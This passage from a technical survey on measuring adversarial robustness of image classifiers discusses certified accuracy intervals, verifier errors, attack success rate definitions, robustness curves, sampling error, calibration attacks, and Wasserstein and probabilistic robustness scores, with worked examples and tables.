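Ladner and colleagues give recent figures for four CIFAR-10 networks. The networks' developer trained them with a method based partly on IBP, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 test images. The last column is the certified accuracy plus the undecided share.

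| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% and 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% and 35.92% |

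At 2/255, the standard network has nearly six points more certified accuracy than the wide one, but ranking them by certified accuracy alone could put the less robust network first. Their intervals overlap, and the wide network's upper limit is higher. If the wide network is robust on more than about 86% of its undecided images, its robust accuracy exceeds the standard network's upper limit.

The figures for 8/255 are not the best reported. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders at that radius.

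Bartoldson and colleagues' model kept about 73.6% accuracy under the strongest attacks at 8/255, roughly twice the certified accuracy in the table. Weak verifiers can explain little of this difference, because CNN-7's robust accuracy cannot be above 36.83%, however good the verifier. Most of it must come from differences between the networks, from successful perturbations that the attacks missed, or from both. Without any certificates, the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' model could be anywhere from 0% to 73.6%. The attack results make a figure near the top of that range much more plausible, but they do not prove it.

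A useful report gives both ends of the interval, the norm and radius, the verifier and its time limit, and the attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does much of this by reporting clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for its models. The midpoint of the interval has no special meaning, since the undecided examples could all be robust or all have errors.

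A weak attack leaves the upper end of the interval too high, and a verifier that is loose or has too little time leaves the lower end too low. A larger network can also widen the interval. At 2/255, a wider version of CNN-7 had more than twice as many undecided images. Training can matter more than the radius. The networks for 8/255 have far fewer undecided images than those for 2/255, probably because their training puts more weight on tight bounds.

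Certified accuracy depends partly on how a network is written, because some forms are harder for the verifier to handle. One group of competition tasks comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons whose state is uncertain. The rewritten network has the same robust accuracy but is harder to certify.

### What certificates leave out

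Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. This matters when a score is very close to zero, because two programs that run the same network can give different answers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could be right. The 2026 competition required the altered input to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result could not be used against a tool that had found a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

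Programming errors can do more damage. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable faults in the reference code for GloRo, a method that trains and certifies Lipschitz-bounded networks. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples for more images than would be possible if that figure were correct. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and formally verified it. However, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports counterexamples to a formally verified certifier, which were possible because its proof assumed exact arithmetic.

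The power method, a common shortcut for computing $L$, creates a similar problem. It approaches a layer's largest stretch factor from below, so stopping it early underestimates $L$ and inflates every radius. If it gave 1.6 instead of 2 for the two-neuron network, the certified radius would be 1.375, beyond the nearest error at 1.105. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the stretch factor from above.

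The competition's organisers also counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. They can usually expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some false proofs may have gone unnoticed. Two groups of tasks address this. One contains counterexamples deliberately placed where PGD is unlikely to find them. The other uses networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

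A certificate covers only the perturbation set it was proved for. A proof for changes of up to 2/255 gives no guarantee at 3/255 or against a rotation. For text, the set can be hard to relate to anything an adversary would write. One group of competition tasks uses classifiers that recognise when a user asks a chatbot for medical advice or whether it is human. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A verifier can prove that the classifier is right throughout the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it.

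## Turning per-example results into a score

A fixed-radius attack gives a right or wrong result for each test example, and a minimum-distance attack gives a distance. Researchers summarize these results in several ways, and the choice of summary can change which model scores better.

### Attack success rate

Papers about attacks often report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and they don't all divide by the same total. In the earlier example with two attacks, a model classified 90 of 100 images correctly. It still classified 52 of those correctly under both attacks, so at least one attack succeeded on the other 38.

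| Images counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 38 that the attacks broke | 90 correct before the attack | 42% |
| 48 wrong after the attack | All 100 | 48% |
| 38 that the attacks broke | All 100 | 38% |

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses the first definition, and Cinà and colleagues use the second, which equals robust error. Calculating robust accuracy from the first also requires the clean accuracy. For example, if clean accuracy is 90% and the rate under the first definition is 42%, robust accuracy is 90% × (1 − 0.42), or about 52%.

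The first definition can make a poor classifier look robust. Suppose a second model classifies only 60 of the 100 images correctly, and the attacks make it misclassify 18 of those. Its attack success rate is 30%, compared with 42% for the first model, but its robust accuracy is 42%, ten points below the first model's. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by all images instead, so their targeted and untargeted rates also have different denominators.

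### Minimum distances and the robustness curve

The five-point linear classifier has minimum distances of 0.30, 0.40, 0.67, 1.00 and 0, so its robustness curve is a staircase.

| Radius | Examples still correct | Robust accuracy | Area under this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.30 | A, B, C, D | 4/5 | 0.240 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | B, C, D | 3/5 | 0.060 |
| 0.40 to 0.67 | C, D | 2/5 | 0.107 |
| 0.67 to 1.00 | D | 1/5 | 0.067 |

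The area under the whole curve is about 0.47, which is also the average of the five distances. This holds for any model, because an example with minimum distance $d_i$ adds a strip of height $1/n$ and width $d_i$:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1[d_i>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i.$$

Many papers on minimum-distance attacks report the median, which is 0.40 here and is the radius at which robust accuracy drops below one half. The median does not depend on how far away the more distant errors are. If D's distance were 10 instead of 1, the median would stay at 0.40, but the mean would rise to 2.27. The median is therefore safer when an attack finds no error for some examples, since the mean then has no finite value.

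Both figures depend on how the evaluator treats examples that the model misclassifies without any perturbation. Both include one such example, E, with a distance of zero. Excluding E raises the mean to 0.59 and the median to 0.53, although the classifier is the same.

A large area can come from robustness at radii that nobody cares about. An evaluator can avoid this by stopping at a maximum radius $R$, which is the same as capping each distance at $R$ before averaging. With $R=0.5$, the five distances become 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and their mean is 0.34.

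Curves with different shapes can also have the same area. Suppose one model is right on every example up to a radius of 4/255 and on none beyond it, and another is right on half the examples up to 8/255 and on none beyond that. Both have an average distance of 4/255. The first model's robust accuracy is 100% at 3/255 and 0% at 6/255, while the second's is 50% at both.

### Rankings that change with the radius

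*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed reporting curves because a score at one radius can mislead in this way. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) checked 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences. Twelve gave results for a single radius, five for a few radii, and five for the full range.

They then attacked small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD in $\ell_\infty$. The table converts their error rates to robust accuracy.

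| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Adversarial training with a margin penalty | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three radii are within the range that researchers use for CIFAR-10, so a developer could truthfully report the result at whichever radius suited the method. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two lists of radii with no radius in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier does better at every radius on the first list and the other does better at every radius on the second.

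A curve can also show that a developer has tuned a model to one radius. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves of networks trained for a radius of 0.1 changed slope at about that radius. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just past the test radius, which raises the score without making the model much more robust.

Larger and newer models show the same instability. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten different radii. In $\ell_2$, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places across the radii. On ImageNet in $\ell_\infty$, all ten models moved by at least two.

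These figures probably overstate the problem for someone with a particular threat model. At very small radii, the ranking is close to a ranking by clean accuracy, so some movement is inevitable. Many models are also nearly tied. At the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, five of the 20 scored between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a shift of under two points could move one of them several places. In $\ell_\infty$, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models that swapped places beyond the customary radius. A swap also matters less at a radius where the correct label may have changed. Risse and colleagues accept that evaluators still need a way to judge which radii are relevant.

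Dong and colleagues plot a second curve, accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. They call a model that fails after 100 steps more resistant than one that fails after 10, although both have a robust accuracy of zero. This curve measures the attacker's effort, and only for the attack that the evaluator ran.

### Attack and defence optimality indices

Areas make it possible to score an attack by how close it comes to the best known result. For each test example, the evaluator takes the smallest distance that any attack in a pool has found. The curve for these distances is the attack frontier. Write $\rho_0$ for the model's clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ for the radius at which the frontier reaches zero, and $S_a$ and $S^*$ for the areas up to that radius under the attack's curve and the frontier. The attack optimality index, which Cinà and colleagues introduced and Scionis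 and colleagues also use, is

$$\text{AOI}=\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_{\min}-S_a}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_{\min}-S^*}.$$

An attack scores 0 if it finds no new errors, because accuracy stays at $\rho_0$ throughout, and 1 if it matches the frontier. For the five-point classifier, $\rho_0$ is 0.8, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 1 and $S^*$ is 0.473. If an attack finds B's error at 0.55 instead of 0.40 and all the others at their true distances, $S_a$ is 0.503 and its index is 0.297/0.327, or 91%.

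The index depends on which attacks are in the pool. If this attack were the only one, the frontier would be its own curve and the index would be 100%. A high index therefore does not rule out errors that every attack in the pool missed.

Scionis and colleagues also define a defence optimality index. This time they take, for each test image, the largest minimum distance that any model in a pool achieves. The resulting curve, the defence frontier, belongs to an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real one. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. Since these areas are average distances, the index is

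$$\text{DOI}=\frac{\text{the model's average minimum distance}}{\text{the average of the largest distance for each image}}.$$

A model with an average distance of 0.47 has an index of 78% if the frontier's average is 0.60. If a new model joins the pool and raises the frontier's average to 0.80, the first model's index falls to 59%, although the model itself has not changed. The indices of the other existing models fall by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. On a fixed test set, ranking by this index is the same as ranking by average minimum distance.

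This removes the need to choose a radius, but it weights every radius up to the end of the curve equally. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest $\ell_\infty$ index scored 87.7%, compared with 83.8% for the runner-up, but at 8/255 its robust accuracy was 66.7%, compared with the runner-up's 67.9%. In a larger reversal, a model trained on three norms at once had an $\ell_2$ index of 60.4%, slightly above the 59.5% of a model trained in $\ell_\infty$, but its robust accuracy at the usual $\ell_2$ radius was 58.9%, compared with 70.3% for the other model. The index therefore ranks these two models in the wrong order for an application that limits the adversary to that radius.

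Scionis and colleagues publish a separate ranking for each norm instead of combining norms in the index, because the $\ell_\infty$ leader came 16th of 20 in $\ell_2$.

### Several types of perturbation

An evaluator who tests a model against several types of perturbation may want a single score. Suppose a model has the following results, where each specialist is a model trained against only one type of perturbation.

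| Perturbation | Model | Specialist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 60% | 65% | 92% |
| $\ell_2$ | 70% | 75% | 93% |
| Elastic warping | 20% | 50% | 40% |

The average accuracy is 50%. That is the right figure if the adversary picks a perturbation type at random with equal chances, but it depends on which attacks are included. Adding four more variants of the $\ell_2$ attack would raise the average without changing the model.

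The worst-type score is 20%, which assumes an adversary who must choose one type for all the examples. The union score assumes a stronger adversary, who can choose a different type for each example. It is the share of examples that survive every type, and it equals ordinary robust accuracy on the union of the separate perturbation sets. Here it could be from 0% to 20%, depending on whether the types break the same images. The five-attack test of Laidlaw and colleagues used a union score.

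Raw accuracy also depends on both the model's weakness and the difficulty of the perturbation. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with a competitiveness ratio, which is 100 times the model's accuracy divided by the best accuracy any model could reach against the same attack. That best accuracy is unknown, so the paper substitutes the accuracy of a specialist, a fairly small network trained on that attack. A large model can beat the specialist and get a ratio above 100. In the example, the average ratio is 75 and the worst is 40.

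The benchmark by Dai and colleagues covers 16 CIFAR-10 models and nine types of perturbation, including colour shifts, elastic warping and changes within an LPIPS distance, each at 20 strengths. The highest average ratio was 67.76, but the highest worst-case ratio, taken over all 180 attacks, was only 3.30. They note that every model does worse than random guessing by this measure. A program that always answered "cat" would be right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack, so its ratio would be at least 10 and it would lead the worst-case ranking. The low scores show that each model has at least one attack that nearly defeats it. But a minimum over 180 attacks depends on a single result, often at a high strength, and gives little information about the other 179.

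The average and worst-case ratios can also move in opposite directions. When Dai and colleagues trained a network for longer, its average ratio generally rose while its worst-case ratio fell, and they traced the fall to elastic warping.

MultiRobustBench also includes a stability constant, which measures sudden drops in accuracy between similar attacks. The change in a model's accuracy between an attack used in its training and another attack of nearly equal difficulty is divided by the difference in difficulty. The constant is the largest such value, so lower is better. The top model in the average ranking has a constant of 1,901. Two attacks that differ by 0.01 points in difficulty and about 19 points in the model's accuracy could produce that value, so tiny differences in difficulty can dominate the result. The MultiRobustBench website recommends comparing stability constants only between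 models with the same training threat model.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different sample from the same source would give a slightly different score. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent examples, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. Bartoldson and colleagues' model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack on 10,000 images, so the margin is 0.9 points. On 1,000 images it would be 2.7 points. Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy of 49% on 500 ImageNet images has a margin of 4.4 points.

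The margin of error covers only the choice of test images. A weak attack makes the score too high on every sample, and a larger test set does not correct this. Sampling error is irrelevant when an evaluator compares two attacks on the same model and the same images. The attack of Pan and colleagues lowered that model's score by 0.12 points by exposing errors on a fixed set of 10,000 images, and testing a different sample would not change those errors.

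Comparing models requires more care. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) warns that leaderboards without error bars present every gap in scores as meaningful. In Scionis and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$ results for CIFAR-10, the top two models scored 67.9% and 67.8% on 1,000 images, a difference of one image.

### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose model A has a robust accuracy of 70% and model B 68%, each measured on 1,000 images. If the evaluator had tested them on two separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$, or 2.1 points. The 95% interval would run from about −2.1 to 6.1 points, which includes zero, so the evaluator could not tell which model was better.

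Usually both models face the same images, and some of those are hard for any model. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by taking the difference image by image. Only the images on which the models disagree contribute. If a share $b$ of images survives only on model A and a share $c$ only on model B, the difference in robust accuracy is $b-c$ and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

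If 35 images survive only on A and 15 only on B, A leads by two points with a standard error of 0.7 points. The interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points, so A is probably better. If the models disagree on 300 images, 160 in A's favour and 140 in B's, the gap is again two points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 5.4. Pairing therefore helps more when the models agree more often.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on language models, calls the gain in precision "free" and recommends publishing the paired differences and their standard errors. Robustness leaderboards could do the same only if they keep the outcome for each image, because two published totals are not enough to work out $b$ and $c$.

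If a model has a random component, its score varies between runs as well as with the choice of test examples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these two sources of noise for language models. On a mathematics test, the noise from the choice of questions was typically less than half the noise from randomness in the models' answers. Averaging several runs reduces the noise from randomness, so repeating the evaluation of a randomized defence may be more useful than adding images.

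### Worst-case scores for probability forecasts

Many classifiers output probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain, and some users rely on them. The log score is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the forecast probability of the true outcome. With two classes, the Brier score is $(1-p_y)^2$. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

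This guarantee can fail when an adversary moves the inputs. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, $a$ and $b$, and the adversary can turn either into the other. The true label is positive with probability 0.9 at $a$ and 0.1 at $b$, and an honest forecaster reports these probabilities. The adversary presents $b$ when the label is positive and $a$ when it is negative, so the forecaster always assigns probability 0.1 to the true label. The log loss is therefore always $-\ln 0.1\approx2.30$, while a forecaster who always answers 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69.

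| Forecast | Log score, no attack | Log score, worst case | Brier score, no attack | Brier score, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.9 at $a$, 0.1 at $b$ | 0.33 | 2.30 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The constant forecast of 0.5 is the best possible under attack. It also equals the true probability for the attacked data, because the adversary can move every example to $a$, where half the labels would then be positive. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives the general theorem. The best achievable worst-case score equals the best ordinary score on data that the adversary has rearranged as harmfully as possible, moving each example by at most ε.

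Cranko, Menon and colleagues (2018) prove in *Monge blunts Bayes* that if an adversary can make the two classes look nearly identical to every classifier the learner may choose from, none of those classifiers scores much better than a constant forecast of 0.5. This holds for any proper score. For a group of scores that includes log and squared error, the adversary can plan its attack without knowing which one the learner uses.

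A good worst-case log score does not guarantee good robust accuracy either. In the two-input example, a forecast of 0.51 at $a$ and 0.49 at $b$ has a worst-case log score of 0.71, close to the best possible 0.69. But if a classifier predicts "positive" whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5, the adversary can make it wrong every time, so its robust accuracy is 0%. Forecasting 0.51 at both inputs gives a log score of 0.69 and a robust accuracy of 50%.

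*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) describes a similar failure when both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, and notes that no convex loss, including the log score, is safe for every data distribution. Frank regards these cases as unusual. When the data have a probability density, the problem arises only if substantially different classifiers are equally good under attack, as "always positive" and "always negative" are in the example. On most real data, then, minimizing the worst-case log score should also maximize robust accuracy, but a network that stops short of the minimum may have a better log score and worse robust accuracy than another.

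### Confidence under attack

An adversary can also distort a model's confidence without changing any of its answers, so robust accuracy stays the same. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies perturbations that must keep the predicted label. These attacks matter when a hospital sends a doctor only the cases the model is unsure about, or when a lender sets interest rates by the estimated chance of default.

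Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. The evaluator groups predictions by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident on average in a group and right 70% of the time, the gap is 20 percentage points. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) tests four attacks that raise or lower confidence without changing the predicted labels. The table gives the highest calibration error that any of the four produced.

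| Network | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Calibration error, no attack | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 3.06% | 18.79% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 20.69% | 25.59% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 2/255 | 3.70% | 47.23% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 2/255 | 9.03% | 13.54% |

Adversarial training limited the increase in calibration error on both datasets. But on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was so poorly calibrated before the attack that it was still the worse calibrated of the two networks under attack. One attack on the adversarially trained ImageNet network lowered its calibration error to 0.91% by making the network more confident.

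Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, measure how far an adversary can move a model's uncertainty in either direction. They use entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, and call the range of values reachable within the ball the uncertainty span. They find that adversarial training also protects against attacks on uncertainty. Computing the span requires no labels, but a narrow span does not show whether the predictions are correct. In the two-input example, the honest forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same entropy, so the span is zero even though the adversary can reverse every answer.

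For a randomized-smoothing model, existing methods can also certify that the confidence in a prediction stays between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ throughout the ball. Emde and colleagues use these limits to bound a version of the Brier score that compares the model's confidence in its answer with 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is worst when confidence is low in right answers and high in wrong ones, so each example contributes at most $(1-l)^2$ if the answer is right and $u^2$ if it is wrong. With limits of 0.6 and 0.95, these maximums are 0.16 and about 0.90.

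Calibration error is harder to bound because it depends on how the predictions fall into groups, so the worst change to one image depends on the others. Emde and colleagues use a numerical solver to search for the worst combination of changes. The solver can miss the maximum, so they call the result an approximate certificate. Among models with certified accuracies of 35% to 38% on CIFAR-10, training on calibration attacks reduced the approximate certified calibration error from 56% to 47% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0.

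Both certified scores leave out images whose predicted label has no certificate at the chosen radius. A model could therefore get a good certified Brier score on a small set of easy images, so readers need to know what share of images was included to interpret the score.

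## Scores that replace the worst case with a distribution or a probability

Robust accuracy uses the same perturbation radius for every test example, and an example fails if the model makes an error anywhere in the ball. Some researchers replace the fixed radius with a single budget that the adversary divides among all the examples. Others ignore errors that fill only a small part of the ball, or average accuracy over random changes. These scores support different claims, and a model can do very well on one and fail another completely.

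### A ball around the whole dataset

A Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one distribution have to move to turn it into another. Write $P$ for the distribution of the test data, $Q$ for the adversary's altered version, and $d(x,x')$ for the distance between an input and its replacement. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(x,x')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

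where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of matching the inputs in $P$ with those in $Q$. Every input keeps its original label. The score is the lowest accuracy that the adversary can cause within a distance ε:

$$\min_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}[f(x)=y].$$

If the adversary moves test example $i$ by a distance $d_i$, it stays within the limit as long as

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

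A Wasserstein ball of order 1 limits the average distance that examples move, and one of order 2 limits the root mean square distance. As the order $p$ grows, the largest distance dominates. At infinite order, no example can move further than ε, which is the usual rule that gives each example its own ball of radius ε. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the general result that the worst expected loss over an infinite-order ball equals the adversarial risk, which is the expected worst-case loss within each example's ball.

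At a finite order, the adversary can leave some examples unchanged and move others far beyond ε. It can still move every example by at most ε, so the finite-order score cannot exceed robust accuracy at the same ε.

The five-point linear classifier has minimum distances of 0.30, 0.40, 0.67 and 1.00 for A to D, and zero for E. With ε = 0.2, an ordinary adversary cannot cause any new errors, but one that can share its budget across the points can.

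| Order | Total budget | How the adversary spends it | Accuracy, moving whole examples | Accuracy, splitting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.2 for each example | Nothing it can do causes a new error | 4/5 | 80% |
| 2 | Squared distances add up to 0.20 | 0.09 on A, 0.11 on part of B | 3/5 | 46% |
| 1 | Distances add up to 1.0 | 0.3 on A, 0.4 on B, 0.3 on part of C | 2/5 | 31% |

The last column treats each example as standing for many similar inputs, so the adversary can move some of them and leave the rest. At order 1, the remaining 0.3 is enough to move 45% of C. In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020), Ho-Nguyen and Wright linked this kind of adversary to the ordinary one. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), Le, Dao and colleagues credit them with reducing the adversary's choice to a fractional knapsack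 problem, which the adversary solves by causing the errors that need the least movement first.

This calculation uses only the minimum distances, so an evaluator who has already run a minimum-distance attack can compute the score for any order and budget without attacking the model again. If the attack overestimated the distances, the score is too high.

A shared budget also makes it harder to defend the assumption that labels stay the same. With ε = 8/255 at order 2, the adversary could leave 99% of the images untouched and change the rest by up to 80/255. At order 1, it could replace about 3% of the images with arbitrary images, and the original labels would still count as correct.

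### Robust networks under a shared budget

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) used Wasserstein balls to train networks. Bai, He and colleagues wrote in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) that researchers who trained networks this way still tested them with ordinary pointwise attacks. Bai's team built an attack for the shared budget and ran it on CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench.

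Their attack is a version of PGD with 50 steps. Each step moves an image further the more sensitive its loss is to change, then rescales all the perturbations together so that their root mean square equals the budget. The attack uses a modified DLR loss that is zero for any image the model already gets wrong, so those images use up no more of the budget.

| Average accuracy of the models | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 |
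|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, same radius for every image | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Shared budget, cross-entropy loss | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Shared budget, ordinary DLR loss | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Shared budget, modified DLR loss | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The adversary with a shared budget is at least as strong as the pointwise one, so the true score against it cannot be higher than the pointwise score. Three of the four scores obtained with the older losses are higher, which shows how poorly those losses suit the task.

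Some models lost much more than others. The table shows four of the $\ell_\infty$ networks at 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Same radius for every image | Shared budget, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.26% | 70.69% | 55.17% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 47.97% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.11% | 59.34% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | 86.04% | 51.56% | 29.66% |

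The second and third networks are half a point apart under the usual pointwise rule and 11 points apart under the shared budget. The network by Gowal and colleagues had the highest shared-budget score in the study, and the pointwise leader came third. This is probably because many images that the other networks classify correctly under perturbations of up to 8/255 are misclassified under slightly larger ones, which a shared budget allows and the usual rule does not.

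These scores are upper bounds and are probably loose. Bai and colleagues used a slower attack to find the distance to an error for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. They then gave their own attack exactly the budget needed to cause all 1,000 errors, and it caused 934. Le and colleagues search for a nearby error for each image and then decide how to divide the budget. At order 2, this gave a lower accuracy than the 2023 attack on every model they tested.

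They also prove that a loss is certain to rank models by this score only if it is a multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant for each label, so evaluators cannot substitute a training loss for the count of errors. With cross-entropy, a model with almost no robust accuracy can get a better score than one with 100%. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.501 everywhere in every ball. Its robust accuracy is 100%, but its worst-case cross-entropy can be as high as 0.691. In another model, the lowest probability of the correct label within the ball is 0.499 for 99% of the examples and 1 for the rest. Its robust accuracy is 1%, but its worst-case cross-entropy is only 0.688. The theorem covers every order, including the infinite one, so it also applies to ordinary adversarial risk.

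Developers can train for the shared budget. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) trained robust networks for up to 20 more passes through the training data. The extra training improved the networks' scores under the shared budget and kept their pointwise robustness, though the gains were smaller for networks first trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

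A model's accuracy will not fall below its Wasserstein score on any distribution within ε of the test data, provided that the labels remain correct for the shifted data. This guarantee would also cover new data from the same source if the test set were large enough to lie within ε of the distribution it came from. However, the bound that Bai and colleagues use for this distance shrinks only as $N^{-1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n$ the number of values in each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this factor is 0.996, and halving it would take about $10^{925}$ times as many images. They mention other work with bounds that avoid this dependence on $n$ under extra assumptions.

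### Ignoring a small fraction of the ball

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, keep a separate ball for each example but accept a few errors inside it. The evaluator chooses a distribution $r$ for the perturbation δ, usually uniform over the ball, and a tolerance ρ. An example counts as correct if the model is right with probability at least $1-\rho$:

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\Big[\Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]\ge1-\rho\Big].$$

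For the five-point classifier with ε = 0.5, errors fill 9% of A's square, 2.25% of B's, 75% of E's and none of C's or D's.

| Tolerance ρ | Examples counted as correct | ProbAcc |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, D | 2/5 |
| 0.01 | C, D | 2/5 |
| 0.05 | B, C, D | 3/5 |
| 0.10 | A, B, C, D | 4/5 |
| 0.50 | A, B, C, D | 4/5 |

At ρ = 0 the score is close to robust accuracy, but it ignores errors that have no volume, such as a single isolated point. At ρ = 0.5 the model has to be right on only half the ball. For a linear classifier the score then equals clean accuracy, because at least half of any ball lies on the same side of the boundary as its centre.

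Nobody can compute the probability exactly for a neural network, so Robey and colleagues draw 100 random perturbations of each test image and count the errors. This takes much less computation than a strong attack, but the estimate is rough. At ρ = 0.01, an example passes if at most one of the 100 draws causes an error. Example B should fail, but it would pass about a third of the time. If errors fill a thousandth of a ball, 100 draws will miss them all about 90% of the time.

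In high dimensions the errors can be far rarer than that and still be easy for an adversary to reach. For example, a linear classifier might have weights of the same size for all 3072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. If changing one value by ε changes the margin by one unit, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by 3072 units. Uniform noise moves some values in a harmful direction and others in a helpful one, so it typically changes the margin by about 32 units. If an image has a margin of 307 units, an adversary needs a tenth of the radius to cause an error. Uniform noise at the full radius would cause an error in fewer than one in $10^{21}$ draws.

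Robey and colleagues trained for this score by drawing random perturbations of each training image and minimising the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of them. They compared networks trained this way with others on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average under random changes | ProbAcc(0.01) | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
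| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Their network did best on the score it was trained for and lost almost no clean accuracy, but it had practically no resistance to an adversary.

They also argue theoretically that worst-case robustness is too strict a requirement. For data in two Gaussian clusters, they show that the accuracy lost by requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, for any fixed ρ above zero, though it does not at ρ = 0. But the probabilistic requirement also becomes weaker as dimensions are added. In 3072 dimensions, a linear classifier is right on 99% of an $\ell_2$ ball if it is right on every point within about 4% of the radius from the centre, so the small loss of accuracy is not surprising.

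### Random noise and common corruptions

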